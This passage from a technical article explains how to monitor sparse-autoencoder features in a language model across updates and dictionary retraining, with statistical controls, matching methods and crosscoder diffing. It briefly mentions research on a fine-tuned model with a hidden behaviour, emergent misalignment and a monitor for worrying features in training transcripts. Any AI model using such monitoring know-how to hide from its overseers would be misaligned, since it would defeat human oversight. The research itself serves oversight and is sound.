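Here $a$ is a shift common to all text, $b$ is the slope, which represents a change in strength, and $e$ is each token's departure from the line. If the feature fires above a threshold $\theta$, it now fires on a typical token whose old score was above the effective threshold, $(\theta - a)/b$. With $\theta = 1.0$, a shift of 0.1 lowers the effective threshold to 0.90, and a slope of 1.1 lowers it to 0.91. Both changes add almost the same texts, so the company has to look at strong activations to tell them apart. An old score of 3.0 becomes 3.1 with the shift and 3.3 with the steeper slope.

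Suppose the 20 dose questions had old scores just below 1.0 and rose slightly, as most text did. The effective threshold moved for these questions. The supplement questions rose from 0.8 to 1.1, while recipes with an old score of 0.8 hardly changed. The supplement questions therefore lie well above the line, and the feature has begun to fire on a new kind of text.

| What the update did | Test on identical text | Result that points to it |
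|---|---|---|
| The feature fires more strongly | Fit the line | Slope above 1, shift near zero |
| The effective threshold moved | Fit the line | Similar shift on all kinds of text |
| The feature fires on different text | Read the texts farthest from the line | They have a subject or form in common |
| The concept's direction turned | Compare dose questions with near misses in each version | The two versions separate them along different directions |
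| Other features replaced this one | List what rose where this feature fell silent | The whole family still recognises dose questions |
| The effect on the output changed | Remove the feature's contribution in each version | The same feature value has a different effect |

An average can hide the first three differences. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* measures each feature's mean value over all examples, including those where the feature is zero. That mean rises if the feature fires more strongly or more often, so the study also tracks the firing rate.

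The correlations that Duan used to test compressed models miss a different kind of change. If a feature became twice as strong everywhere, its correlation would still be perfect. Correlations are better at detecting changes in a feature's firing pattern. Even with 6-bit weights, no active feature in Gemma-2-2B fell below a correlation of 0.5, so rounding distorted many features without destroying them.

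The share of features that "survive" depends heavily on the cutoff. For Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, it was 80% with a cutoff of 0.80, 62% with 0.90 and 44% with 0.95. In Gemma, 92% of the quarter of features with the highest peak activations survived, compared with 5% of the quarter with the lowest. An operator who expects frequent updates can use peak activation to help choose which features to watch.

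### Direction, replacement and effect on the output

The dictionary's own directions stay fixed, but the direction in which the model represents a concept can turn. To measure this, the company subtracts the mean activation on near misses from the mean activation on dose questions, separately in each version:

$$m_v = \mathbb{E}[h_v \mid \text{dose}] - \mathbb{E}[h_v \mid \text{near miss}]$$

The company then computes the cosine between $m_{\text{old}}$ and $m_{\text{new}}$. The subtraction removes any shift common to both groups. Because the means come from a limited number of texts, the company also needs a baseline, which it can get by computing the direction separately on each half of the panel within the same version.

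An update can stop a feature from firing by rotating the concept's direction, even if the model still represents the concept as clearly as before. Suppose the feature's encoder weights lie exactly along the old direction, and the update rotates the concept's direction by 40 degrees without changing its strength. The feature then receives only 77% of the former signal, so a question that scored 1.2 now scores 0.92, below the threshold. A probe retrained on the updated model would still detect the question.

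Replacement of one feature by another looks similar if the company watches only the original feature instead of the whole family. If an insulin feature seems to have taken over from the general dose feature, the company should check that the insulin feature rose on the same tokens where the dose feature fell. Otherwise, it could mistake two unrelated changes that cancel out in the family's total for a replacement.

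The effect on the output needs a separate test because it depends on layers that come after the SAE. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) approximates the effect of removing a feature as

$$\Delta\text{output} \approx -z_j\,J\,d_j$$

where $z_j$ is the feature's value, $d_j$ is its decoder direction, and $J$ describes how the output responds to small changes in the activation. An update that alters only the later layers changes $J$ and leaves every $z_j$ the same. The monitor would show no difference, although the same feature could now have a stronger or weaker influence on the reply.

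*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* tested this influence by adding the directions of features that training had strengthened to the original model's activations. The share of mathematics problems with a correct answer in the required format rose from 5.0% to a peak of 19.2%, close to the trained model's 17.5%. Adding random directions did not produce the same peak. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less, so these features mainly affected how the model presented its answers.

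### Why Galichin and colleagues speak of redeployed features

Galichin and colleagues, whose measurements of base and chat models appeared in the crossed comparison, ran the largest test of what chat training does to existing features. They ran 10 million tokens of ordinary text through both versions of six models. To study real divergence, they kept only the 13% to 17% of tokens where the two versions' activations had a cosine below 0.9.

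On these tokens they computed two ratios. The explained ratio compares the error of the base model's SAE on the chat activation with the distance between the two activations:

$$\mathrm{ER} = \frac{\lVert h_{\text{chat}} - \hat{h}_{\text{chat}} \rVert^2}{\lVert h_{\text{chat}} - h_{\text{base}} \rVert^2}$$

They average the numerator and denominator as mean squared errors. A ratio below 1 means that the SAE's reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is. The feature-overlap ratio is the overlap measure from Mei and Ma's prompt experiments, applied to the sets of active features $A$ in the two versions:

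$$\mathrm{IR} = \frac{|A_{\text{base}} \cap A_{\text{chat}}|}{|A_{\text{base}} \cup A_{\text{chat}}|}$$

The explained ratio ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, and the overlap from 0.1 to 0.5. These SAEs allow 100 active features per token, so an overlap of 0.5 means that about 67 are the same, and 0.1 means about 18.

Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features fire and seldom creates new ones. They argue that the low overlap doesn't simply mean that the old dictionary describes the chat model badly, because its reconstructions remain fairly good.

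The evidence for good reconstruction is weaker than the explained ratio makes it look. Two activations of equal length with a cosine of 0.9 have a squared distance equal to 20% of their squared length. An SAE that misses 10% of every activation's squared length would therefore have an explained ratio of 0.5, regardless of what fine-tuning changed. The missing 10% could include anything new in the chat model.

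The overlap also lacks a baseline. In Mei and Ma's experiments, adding an irrelevant sentence lowered the overlap to 0.38 without any change to the model. Bolik and colleagues point out that competition in a TopK SAE also makes some turnover unavoidable. An overlap between 0.1 and 0.5 shows that different features fire, but not that fine-tuning reassigned them in a meaningful way.

Other studies limit how far this conclusion generalises. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) used crosscoders, which learn one set of features for several models at once. The original and tuned models shared most features, but supervised fine-tuning quickly added many specialised ones, while reinforcement learning made more restrained changes. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) found that the original dictionary effectively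 collapsed on the fine-tuned image encoder's activations. After each update, an operator should therefore measure how well the old dictionary reconstructs the new activations before using its features to describe the change.

### The refusal case

Galichin and colleagues also looked for existing features behind the refusal of harmful requests, a behaviour that base models lack. In both versions of Gemma-2-2B, they ranked features by how much more strongly each fired on harmful instructions than on harmless ones. The two versions shared only 5 of their top 64 features.

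Two random picks of 64 features from 65,536 would share about 0.06 features on average, so the two lists are related. But most of the features that distinguish harmful requests in the chat model were not among the leading ones in the base model, although all of them came from the base model's dictionary. A weighted sum of the 64 chat-selected directions had a cosine of 0.51 with the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests in the chat model's activations, compared with 0.34 for the base-selected directions. A causal test gave evidence that the chat-selected features help control refusal.

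However, the two versions did not process identical text. The chat model received each instruction in its chat template, while the base model received it in a plain format because base models have no template. The last token before the reply, where the researchers read the activations, also differed. Mei and Ma's results show that a format wrapper can change most active features, so some of the turnover may come from the format. Running the base model on the chat template as well would show how much.

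### High similarity in activations, low similarity in features

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned the small chat model Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks. Three runs used 2,000 examples each, and the fourth, on tool calls, used 50. Chopra then compared the model's activations on held-out examples before and after training, along with the feature values from a frozen SAE with 262,144 features. The table gives the average cosine similarity between the vectors before and after training, where 1 means that they point in the same direction.

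| Task | Activations, layer 13 | Features, layer 13 | Activations, layer 22 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.992 | 0.830 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.993 | 0.909 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.996 | 0.883 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calls | 0.995 | 0.957 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

A cosine of 0.99 is weak evidence of stability in this model, although Chopra concludes that the apparent stability of the activations hides a substantial change in meaning. Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, ran 20 unrelated factual sentences through the same model and found an average cosine of 0.988 in the middle layer. Chopra's layer 13 is also in the middle, so the activations for the same text before and after fine-tuning were hardly more similar than those for two unrelated sentences. This comparison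 is rough because the studies used different texts.

Cosines can be this high because activations share a large constant part. Suppose every activation is the sum of a common vector of length 10 and a perpendicular, text-specific part of length 1. An update could replace a text's specific part with one perpendicular to it, and the cosine between the old and new activations would still be 0.99. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) found a large common part in GPT-2 and Gemma 2 and subtracted the mean before computing cosines. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) judged the base version of Gemma 3 1B unsuitable for comparisons based on raw cosines. An SAE already subtracts a constant vector, which may explain part of the gap in Chopra's table.

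Thresholds can also turn a small change in the activation into a long list of changed features. If a feature fires only when its score is above 1.0, a fall in the score from 1.01 to 0.99 changes the feature's value from 1.01 to zero.

### A random change of the same size

To find out how much of the divergence comes from size alone, the company can replace the update's change with a random one:

1. For each token, subtract the old activation from the new one and record the length of the difference.
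2. Add a vector of that length in a random direction to the old activation.
3. Run the result through the same SAE and compute the same statistics as for the real update.
4. Repeat with many random directions to see how much the statistics vary.

If random changes also lower the feature cosine to about 0.56, Chopra's lowest figure is weak evidence of what the model learned. If they lower it only to 0.90, the real update must have moved activations along directions that strongly affect the dictionary's features. Chopra perturbed activations only along the main directions of the real change, so the study lacks a comparison with random changes.

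Chopra's results for individual features need the same control. Code features were the largest group of features that switched on or off in layer 22 after training on mathematics or logical inference, although neither task involves programming. They might switch just as easily under any disturbance. The percentages also come from short lists, with 5 code features out of 20 for mathematics and 4 out of 10 for inference.

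Chopra also reports that safety training affects early layers most, based on 30 features switching in layer 7 and 10 in layer 22. But the analysis lists ten features for each unusual direction, so these numbers reflect three directions in layer 7 and one in layer 22. The cosines in layer 7 after safety training were similar to those after mathematics training, and the features diverged far more in layer 22.

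A random direction is a lenient baseline for a single feature. In a space with $d$ dimensions, a random change of length $\epsilon$ moves the score of a feature with unit-length encoder weights by about $\epsilon/\sqrt{d}$. With Gemma's 1,152 dimensions, that is $\epsilon/34$, whereas a change along the encoder weights moves the score by the full $\epsilon$. Real activations vary mostly along a limited number of directions, so even an unremarkable update may move a feature more than random noise does. A stricter control adds to each token's activation the change that the update made to another, randomly chosen token. This keeps the usual directions of change but breaks their connection with the text. If the dose feature gains as many firings under this control as under the real update, the update has probably shifted activations in a similar way across all kinds of text.

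The control matters for firing rates too, because random changes do not always cancel out. Suppose 300 of the panel's dose questions score just below the threshold and 100 score just above it. If a random disturbance moves a fifth of each group across the threshold, the feature gains 60 questions and loses 20. The net gain of 40 is the same as in the earlier panel example, where it was more than four times its standard error. A paired test can show that the rate changed, but not that the model learned anything about doses.

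As a control, *Reuse or Relearn?* (2026) replaced each fine-tuning update to the weights of models for satellite data with a random matrix of the same size. It then measured how intact the main directions of the weights remained, with higher scores meaning more intact. In attention layers, the random updates averaged 0.67 and the real ones 0.39. Size alone therefore did not explain how much the real updates changed these directions, although one model with small matrices was an exception.

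Cao, Li and Zhu (2026), in *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation*, removed a frequency band associated with alpha waves from recordings of brain activity. The resulting change in how often SAE features fired was 7.33 times as large as the change from removing a control band. But removing the alpha band also changed the signal far more, and matching the size of the changes to the signal substantially reduced the difference in firing without eliminating it.

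### Representations can change while behaviour stays stable

Even a change that passes these controls is not necessarily a fault. Similarly, the brain cells that respond to a familiar place or smell can change over weeks while the animal behaves as before. *Learning continually with representational drift* (van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues, 2025) defines representational drift as a lasting, cumulative change in how a network represents a task without a change in its performance. The paper classes a change as learning or forgetting if performance also changes, and as noise if the responses return to their earlier state.

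Researchers have reported drift in rodents, primates, songbirds, humans and zebrafish, but bats on fixed flight routes keep very stable responses. Even when individual cells drift, researchers can often still read much the same information from a large population.

Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, reproduced the effect in artificial networks. They trained a network on 18 cognitive tasks in sequence and mixed in examples from earlier tasks so that it would not forget those tasks. Accuracy stayed at 95% or higher in almost every test, but the correlation between the network's early and late activity on the same inputs fell to 0.59.

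Si and Qin trained an image network with a penalty for changing its representation of the first task. Accuracy on that task stayed the same, but the network learned new tasks less well. They caution that the penalty may have hindered learning for reasons unrelated to drift. Still, an operator who asks developers to keep a model's features fixed for monitoring should check how much this limits its ability to learn new tasks. A less rigid approach, used in the CLIP study, penalises both changes outside the old dictionary's directions and the activation of additional features. This kept reconstruction error low and the features comparable.

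*Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) explains how a network's behaviour can stay stable while its activity changes. If later parts of the network use only certain directions in the activity, changes perpendicular to those directions don't affect them. Small random changes can also average out across many units. In the study's simulations, this required a few thousand units, but a few hundred were enough when the drift was perpendicular.

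An update can also adjust a model's later layers, but it leaves a frozen dictionary unchanged. The dose feature can therefore become less accurate while the assistant answers dose questions as well as before. The assistant's answers can also change while the feature stays stable, if the later layers have changed.

In the invented case, the company should therefore compare both versions' answers to the supplement questions, then remove the dose feature's contribution and compare the answers again. Suppose the new version adds overdose warnings to its answers about protein powder, and the warnings disappear after the removal. This would mean that the representation change affects users, and the company can decide whether the warnings are useful. If the answers are equally good and the removal makes no difference, the model may not need correcting, but the monitor does, because it now counts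 supplement questions as dose questions.

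## Matching features when the dictionary is retrained

The company eventually has to replace its dictionary. People start asking about products that no feature covers, or updates change the model's activations so much that the old dictionary reconstructs them poorly. If a new model uses longer activation vectors, the old weights don't fit.

Replacing the dictionary breaks the time series. Feature numbers apply only within one training run, so feature 4107 in the old dictionary is unrelated to feature 4107 in the new one. The company can look for the new feature that most resembles its dose feature, but even the best match may fire on somewhat different text. If the old feature fires in 5.0% of June's conversations and the new one in 4.2% of July's, the drop could come entirely from the change of dictionary.

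### How far two training runs disagree

As mentioned earlier, SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights, which depend on a number called the seed, learn partly different features. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, measured the difference on Pythia-160M, a small open model. They trained SAEs with 16,384 features on the same 500 million tokens from three seeds. They then paired the features of two SAEs $A$ and $B$ one to one, choosing the pairing $\sigma$ with the highest average similarity of direction:

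$$\mathrm{MCC}(A,B) = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\cos\big(a_i,\,b_{\sigma(i)}\big)\big|$$

TopK SAEs scored about 0.80, where 1 would mean identical dictionaries. The average hides a large difference between common and rare features:

| Activations per million tokens | Features | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
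| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

A dose feature that fires on 0.01% of tokens would be in the middle row. Similarities in that row have a standard deviation of 0.21, so the company could easily find a near-perfect counterpart or a poor one.

Song and colleagues also had a language model rate how similar the descriptions of paired features were in meaning. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3 out of 10, and those between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1. About one feature in six had no partner above 0.58.

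An ordinary SAE would probably score below 0.80, because Song and colleagues chose each design's training settings to maximise this score. They cite work by Paulo and Belrose in which standard SAEs trained from different seeds shared as little as 30% of their features.

Two runs can disagree without either being wrong. In a test on artificial data, Song and colleagues gave the SAE twice as many features as there were true concepts. Its features matched the true directions with an average cosine of 0.95, but features from two runs matched each other at only 0.77. Several learned features could fit the same concept about equally well, and each run learned a different selection.

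### What "the same feature" can mean

Direction is only one basis for comparison. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* defines three similarities between a feature $j$ in one dictionary and a feature $k$ in another. Similarity of direction is the cosine between their decoder directions. Similarity of effect compares how the model's output changes when each feature's contribution is removed. Similarity of firing pattern compares their values $z_j$ and $z_k$ on the same text:

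$$\rho_{jk} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_j z_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[z_j^2]\;\mathbb{E}[z_k^2]}}$$

It is 0 if the features never fire together and 1 if their values are always proportional.

The paper proves that comparing features by direction can give the opposite result from comparing them by when they fire, even if the features reconstruct every activation exactly. Suppose that all activations lie along one direction and differ only in strength. Two features could share that direction, with one firing when the strength is at most 2 and the other when it is above 2, so they would never fire together. Suppose instead that every activation contains two perpendicular directions in equal amounts, with one feature for each. These features always fire together at equal strength, but their directions have a cosine of 0.

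If the company matched features by direction alone, it could replace its dose feature with one that fires only on the most explicit dose questions. Matching by firing pattern is better for a firing-rate series.

Similarity of effect depends on both when two features fire and how their directions affect the output. If the later layers respond linearly, it equals the activation similarity $\rho_{jk}$ multiplied by the cosine between the two directions' effects on the output. It therefore cannot exceed $\rho_{jk}$, so features that seldom fire together score low even if they would affect the output identically on the same text. Two almost parallel directions can have opposite effects if the component they share does not affect the output.

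Matching each old feature to its single best new feature fails when a feature splits, so the paper uses optimal transport, a method of turning one distribution into another with the smallest total penalty. Each feature's weight is its share of the dictionary's energy, where energy is the average squared feature value. A plan $P$ distributes the weight of every old feature among the new ones, and moving weight from old feature $j$ to new feature $k$ adds a penalty of $2(1-\rho_{jk})$ per unit. The chosen plan minimises the total penalty plus a small term that favours spreading the weight out.

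Suppose the new dictionary splits the dose feature into features for adults, children and pets, with 60%, 30% and 10% of its energy. Considered on its own, this split gives a plan that divides the old feature's weight in the same proportions. The old feature's similarity to the three new ones is only 0.77, 0.55 and 0.32, so if we looked for a single counterpart, we would match it to the adult feature and count the other two as new.

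Absorption also appears in the plan. If an insulin feature in the new dictionary absorbs part of the dose feature, the plan moves the corresponding share of the old dose feature's energy to it. The proof covers an idealised case in which the dictionary contains only the features involved and the penalty tends to zero. In a full dictionary, some of the same weight can go to other features, so the shares are approximate.

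Correspondence can also be lopsided. Two SAEs for TinyStories-1M, a tiny model trained on children's stories, each had a feature for "mom", "dad" and "my". The plan gave 99% of the first feature's weight to the second, but this made up only 55% of the second feature's weight, so the second evidently covered more than the first.

How much two dictionaries disagree also depends on the text. The average transport cost between five SAEs that differed only in their seeds was 1.028 on stories about animals and 1.054 on stories about families. Both the features' weights and their tendency to fire together changed between the topics. The paper separates these two effects by changing one at a time and averaging over both orders, as in the crossed comparison, and attributes 64% of the difference to the weights and 36% to the features' tendency to fire together.

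That difference between topics did not generalise to three larger models with ten seeds each, where the confidence intervals included zero. In one GPT-2 analysis, the two parts had opposite signs and partly cancelled. Other results matter more for monitoring. In TinyStories-1M with five seeds, the choice of seeds contributed about twice as much standard error as the choice of documents, and collecting more text would not reduce the error from seeds. Across the larger models, low-energy features that together held 10% of the energy produced 28% to 40% of the total disagreement.

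### Four ways to link old and new features

| Method | What links a feature to its counterpart | What the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed and independent SAEs | Similar values on the same inputs | Both model versions, with an SAE trained on each |
| Continued training | The feature's number | The old SAE as a starting point |
| One-to-one assignment | The best overall pairing by firing pattern | Feature values from both SAEs on the same text |
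| Crosscoder | One feature with a direction in each model | Both models' activations on the same text |

#### A fixed SAE combined with independent ones

Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, followed features in an image classifier as it learned. They saved the model at many checkpoints and trained a separate SAE with 960 features for each layer of each one. To look for a feature from one checkpoint in another, they compute two scores on the same images:

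1. Run the original SAE on the other checkpoint's activations, and correlate the feature's values with its original values.
2. Correlate the feature's original values with those of every feature in the other checkpoint's own SAE, and keep the highest correlation.

They use the higher of the two scores because either can be low even when the model still represents the feature. The fixed SAE may miss a feature whose direction has rotated or split, and the independently trained SAE may not have learned the feature.

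Keeping the scores separate is more informative for monitoring. If the dose feature still works in the old SAE but has no counterpart in the new one, retraining has probably lost it. If only the new SAE contains it, the model has probably changed how it represents doses. If both scores are low, the model may no longer represent the concept in a similar way, although both SAEs could have missed it.

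Taking the higher score makes false losses less likely but false matches more likely. The best of 960 correlations will be above zero by chance, and the best of a million will be higher. The operator can estimate the chance level by shuffling the inputs for one of the SAEs before searching for matches. Järve and colleagues note that their rank correlation handles zeros poorly, which matters because sparse features are zero on most inputs. They leave repeating the work with several seeds to future research.

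#### Continuing to train the old SAE

Another approach is to start the new SAE from the old one's weights. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) does this from each checkpoint of a model to the next, using a method called SAE-Track. Each feature keeps its number, so the researcher can measure how far its direction turns. Stage-wise diffing, published by Bricken and colleagues the same year, applies the idea to fine-tuning, using the four combinations of model and text described earlier.

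A feature can keep its number in the dictionary while its meaning changes, because further training can rotate it towards something else. Features can also rotate for reasons unrelated to the change being studied. Bricken and colleagues found one that changed sharply in the model with the hidden behaviour and apparently also in the control model without it. The feature had nothing to do with that behaviour, and they suspect that the starting dictionary had predisposed it to change. They also warn that fine-tuning might rotate the whole representation without making any important difference to how the model works.

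Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, extended the method to language models trained to accept images. They started from SAEs for the original language models and continued training them on activations from 50,000 image-question pairs. They trained one version of each SAE only on activations from text tokens, another only on those from image tokens, and a third on both.

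The text-only SAEs had the lowest reconstruction error and stayed closest to the original dictionary. The feature directions in the other two versions changed more in the early layers, although all three versions were trained on the same model. A dictionary's directions therefore depend on its training inputs as well as on the model. If the company trains its new SAE on this year's conversations, some feature directions will change just because the training inputs did.

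Batra and colleagues select features that respond to images and whose directions are among the 25% that turned most. A quarter of the features will always meet the second condition, even if the directions hardly turned, so the selection alone doesn't show that image training changed the selected features. The evidence that these features matter is that removing the top ones for spatial relations lowered accuracy on questions about those relations by 6% to 31%, while accuracy on general questions about images changed by at most 1.5%. However, each feature's test questions came from the examples that activated it most strongly, so the effect is probably larger than it would be on typical questions.

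As with refitting, a control run on the old model and old text shows how much of the turning comes from the extra training itself.

#### One-to-one assignment by firing pattern

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained independent SAEs at seven points in the training of two Pythia models. They matched neighbouring checkpoints in three steps:

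1. Run both SAEs on the same 20,000 token positions and correlate the values of every old feature with those of every new one.
2. Use the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation.
3. Keep pairs with a correlation of at least 0.5. Count an unmatched old feature as having died and an unmatched new one as having been born.

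About 50 features in each model persisted through most of training. After 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, their firing patterns were already close to their final patterns, but their directions were still almost unrelated to their final directions. Matching features by direction would therefore have missed this continuity.

The method also counts differences between seeds as births and deaths. Suppose that after an update 30% of the company's features have no match in the new SAE. If two SAEs trained on the unchanged model with different seeds also leave 20% unmatched, only the additional 10 points are evidence of a change in the model. Stecher and colleagues repeated their analysis with other seeds and found that the number of persistent features varied by at most 12%, but this doesn't show that the same features persisted. They also trained each SAE on fewer than 300,000 tokens, compared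 with 500 million in the test by Song and colleagues, and shorter training may make the features depend more on the seed.

One of their cases shows how to check an apparent loss of most features. In the last layer of Pythia-160M, the number of active features fell from 612 to 39 between two checkpoints, while the model's prediction loss kept improving. Training the SAE on ten times as much data at the final checkpoint gave 38 active features instead of 37, so insufficient SAE training was not the cause. The raw activations had also changed. Their average length rose from 62 to 99, and their largest single entry fell from 108 to 15. But the SAE described the new activations so poorly that its list of surviving features was little evidence of which concepts the model had kept.

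One-to-one pairing cannot represent a split. If the dose feature divides into three, only one of the new features can be paired with the old one, and the other two have to be counted as births or take some other feature's place in the pairing. Transport plans can represent splits but are harder to turn into a single time series.

### Crosscoders and false "model-only" features

A crosscoder avoids matching by learning one dictionary for two models. It processes the same text through both models and computes a single set of feature values $f_j(x)$ from the two activations. Each feature has a separate direction for each model:

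$$\hat h^{\text{old}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\,\text{old}} + b^{\text{old}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{new}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\,\text{new}} + b^{\text{new}}$$

If a crosscoder feature's direction for the old model has almost no length, the feature contributes only to the new model. Researchers first interpreted such features as concepts that the new model had learned. Each feature has a single set of values for both models, so it has no separate firing rates for the old and new ones. A crosscoder can therefore help identify which concepts to investigate, but it cannot continue the company's series.

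Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that many of these "model-only" features were false. Original crosscoders keep features sparse by adding a penalty to the training loss:

$$\sum_j f_j(x)\left(\lVert d_j^{\,\text{old}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\,\text{new}}\rVert\right)$$

This penalty causes two errors. In "complete shrinkage", a concept is present but weaker in the old model, and the penalty shrinks its direction there to zero. The concept then becomes part of the old model's reconstruction error. In "latent decoupling", the old model has the concept, but the crosscoder reconstructs it from other features. For example, a shared feature with two directions of length 1 incurs the same penalty as two separate features, one for each model, with the same values, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared feature.

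Minder and colleagues detect both errors with a test called Latent Scaling. For a supposedly new feature, they find the multiple $\beta^{\text{old}}$ of its contribution $f_j(x)\,d_j^{\,\text{new}}$ that best fits the old model's activations, and the multiple $\beta^{\text{new}}$ that best fits the new model's. The ratio $\beta^{\text{old}}/\beta^{\text{new}}$ is near 0 if the concept is specific to the new model and near 1 if both models have it. Repeating the test on the reconstruction error reveals shrinkage, and repeating it on the reconstruction reveals decoupling.

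The original crosscoder, trained on the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B, labelled 3,176 features as chat-only, and most of them failed the test. Most of the chat-only features passed when the crosscoder was trained with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features across a batch of text and has no penalty on length. Under BatchTopK, two separate features take up two places where a shared feature would take up one, so sharing leaves room for other features.

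A causal test supported this result. Minder and colleagues ranked an equal number of features from each crosscoder by how one-sided their directions were. With BatchTopK, adding the top half to the base model's activations closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions near the start of replies, and adding the bottom half closed 6%. With the original crosscoder, the top half closed no more of the gap than the bottom half.

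Even with BatchTopK, Minder and colleagues say they cannot tell whether a chat-only feature represents a newly learned concept or an old one that fires on different text. About 40% of the chat-only features fired mainly on the tokens that mark whose turn it is in a conversation, so many may reflect the chat format.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, adapt crosscoders to find differences that the standard design misses. They reserve some features for each model and prevent those features from contributing to the other model. In artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, this design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than the standard one but usually produced more false positives. They consider this worthwhile in a safety audit, where missing a feature is worse than checking an extra one.

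*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) addresses fine-tuning on a narrow task, which makes changes so small and rare that a crosscoder can ignore them and still reconstruct both models well. The method adds a loss for failing to predict the difference between the two models' activations, and allows only non-shared features to help predict it. In ten test models with known changes, the researchers examined the three most one-sided features, and amplifying or suppressing the features they found changed the trained behaviour. This is good evidence that the method can find real changes, but it doesn't show how often the method reports a change when there is none.

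To estimate how many model-only features are false, the operator can train the crosscoder on two copies of the same model, with the same settings and text as in the real comparison. Any model-only features in this control are false, and their number is the baseline for the real comparison. The control is especially important for the design with reserved features, because the crosscoder will probably learn to use them even if the models are identical.

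The control can expose decoupling, but it can miss shrinkage, because shrinkage usually begins with a concept that is weaker in one model, and identical copies have no such concept. To check for shrinkage, the operator can artificially weaken a known direction in one copy or apply Latent Scaling to the real comparison. The optimal-transport paper uses a related check for dictionaries. Its penalty produces a nonzero difference even when an SAE is compared with itself, and subtracting this baseline reduced the measured difference between topics by about 75% at the strongest penalty tested.

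### Running old and new dictionaries side by side

Whichever matching method it uses, the company should run the old and new dictionaries on the same activations before it switches. It should also train the new dictionary from several seeds and accept a change as real only if it is larger than the differences between the resulting dictionaries. The table shows the dose feature and its closest match in each of five new dictionaries. All the rates come from running the updated model on the old and new conversations from the crossed comparison.

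| Dictionary | Old conversations | New conversations | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 3.2% | 5.0% | 1.8 points |
| New, seed 1 | 2.6% | 4.2% | 1.6 points |
| New, seed 2 | 3.0% | 4.6% | 1.6 points |
| New, seed 3 | 2.4% | 4.3% | 1.9 points |
| New, seed 4 | 2.9% | 4.4% | 1.5 points |
| New, seed 5 | 2.7% | 4.6% | 1.9 points |

All six dictionaries show a rise of at least 1.5 points, so the choice of dictionary doesn't explain the rise. The levels are less consistent. If the company switched to seed 1 without an overlap, its chart would show a fall from 5.0% to 4.2% even though the conversations hadn't changed. It should plot the old and new series separately and recompute the new one for as many past months as its stored text or activations allow. Joining the two by multiplying the new series by 5.0/4.2 (about 1.19) would be risky, because the ratio on the old conversations is 3.2/2.6 (about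 1.23) and could change again as the mix of text changes.

The rise averaged 1.7 points across the five new dictionaries, with a standard deviation of 0.19. If these rises are normally distributed, one from a sixth seed has a 95% chance of being within about 0.6 points of that average. A rise of 1.4 points in a later dictionary would therefore not be evidence of a change.

Training with different seeds measures only the effect of the random start. If the company also trains the new dictionaries on newer text, the results of Batra and colleagues suggest that this may change the features too. Training one more dictionary on the old text, with the same settings, would show how much of the difference comes from the text. If training several full dictionaries is impractical, two seeds are still better than one, because a single new dictionary gives no estimate of how much the features vary between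 seeds.

If the company can define a concept, it doesn't have to find the old feature's successor. It can assemble a new dose family from the reference panel, use labelled conversations to correct both series for missed questions and false firings, and compare the two estimated shares of dose questions. The company still has to match features that nobody has defined independently. Many of these are rare, and rare features are the least consistent across seeds.

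## What laboratories and researchers have found by tracking features

Published studies of features over time differ in whether they kept the inputs, the model or the dictionary fixed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report on the model's safety tests, compares features early and late in training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a monitor that searched training transcripts for worrying features. OpenAI compared features before and after fine-tuning in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran one open model on the games that another had played.

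| Study | Inputs | Model that the SAE reads | Dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompts only | Fixed | Early and final versions | Fixed |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompts and responses | Prompts fixed, responses possibly not | Early and final versions | Fixed |
| OpenAI's fine-tuning study | Fixed | Before and after fine-tuning | Fixed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, training transcripts | Changing | Changing | Fixed |
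| Yan and colleagues | Changing | Fixed | Fixed |

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 before and after training

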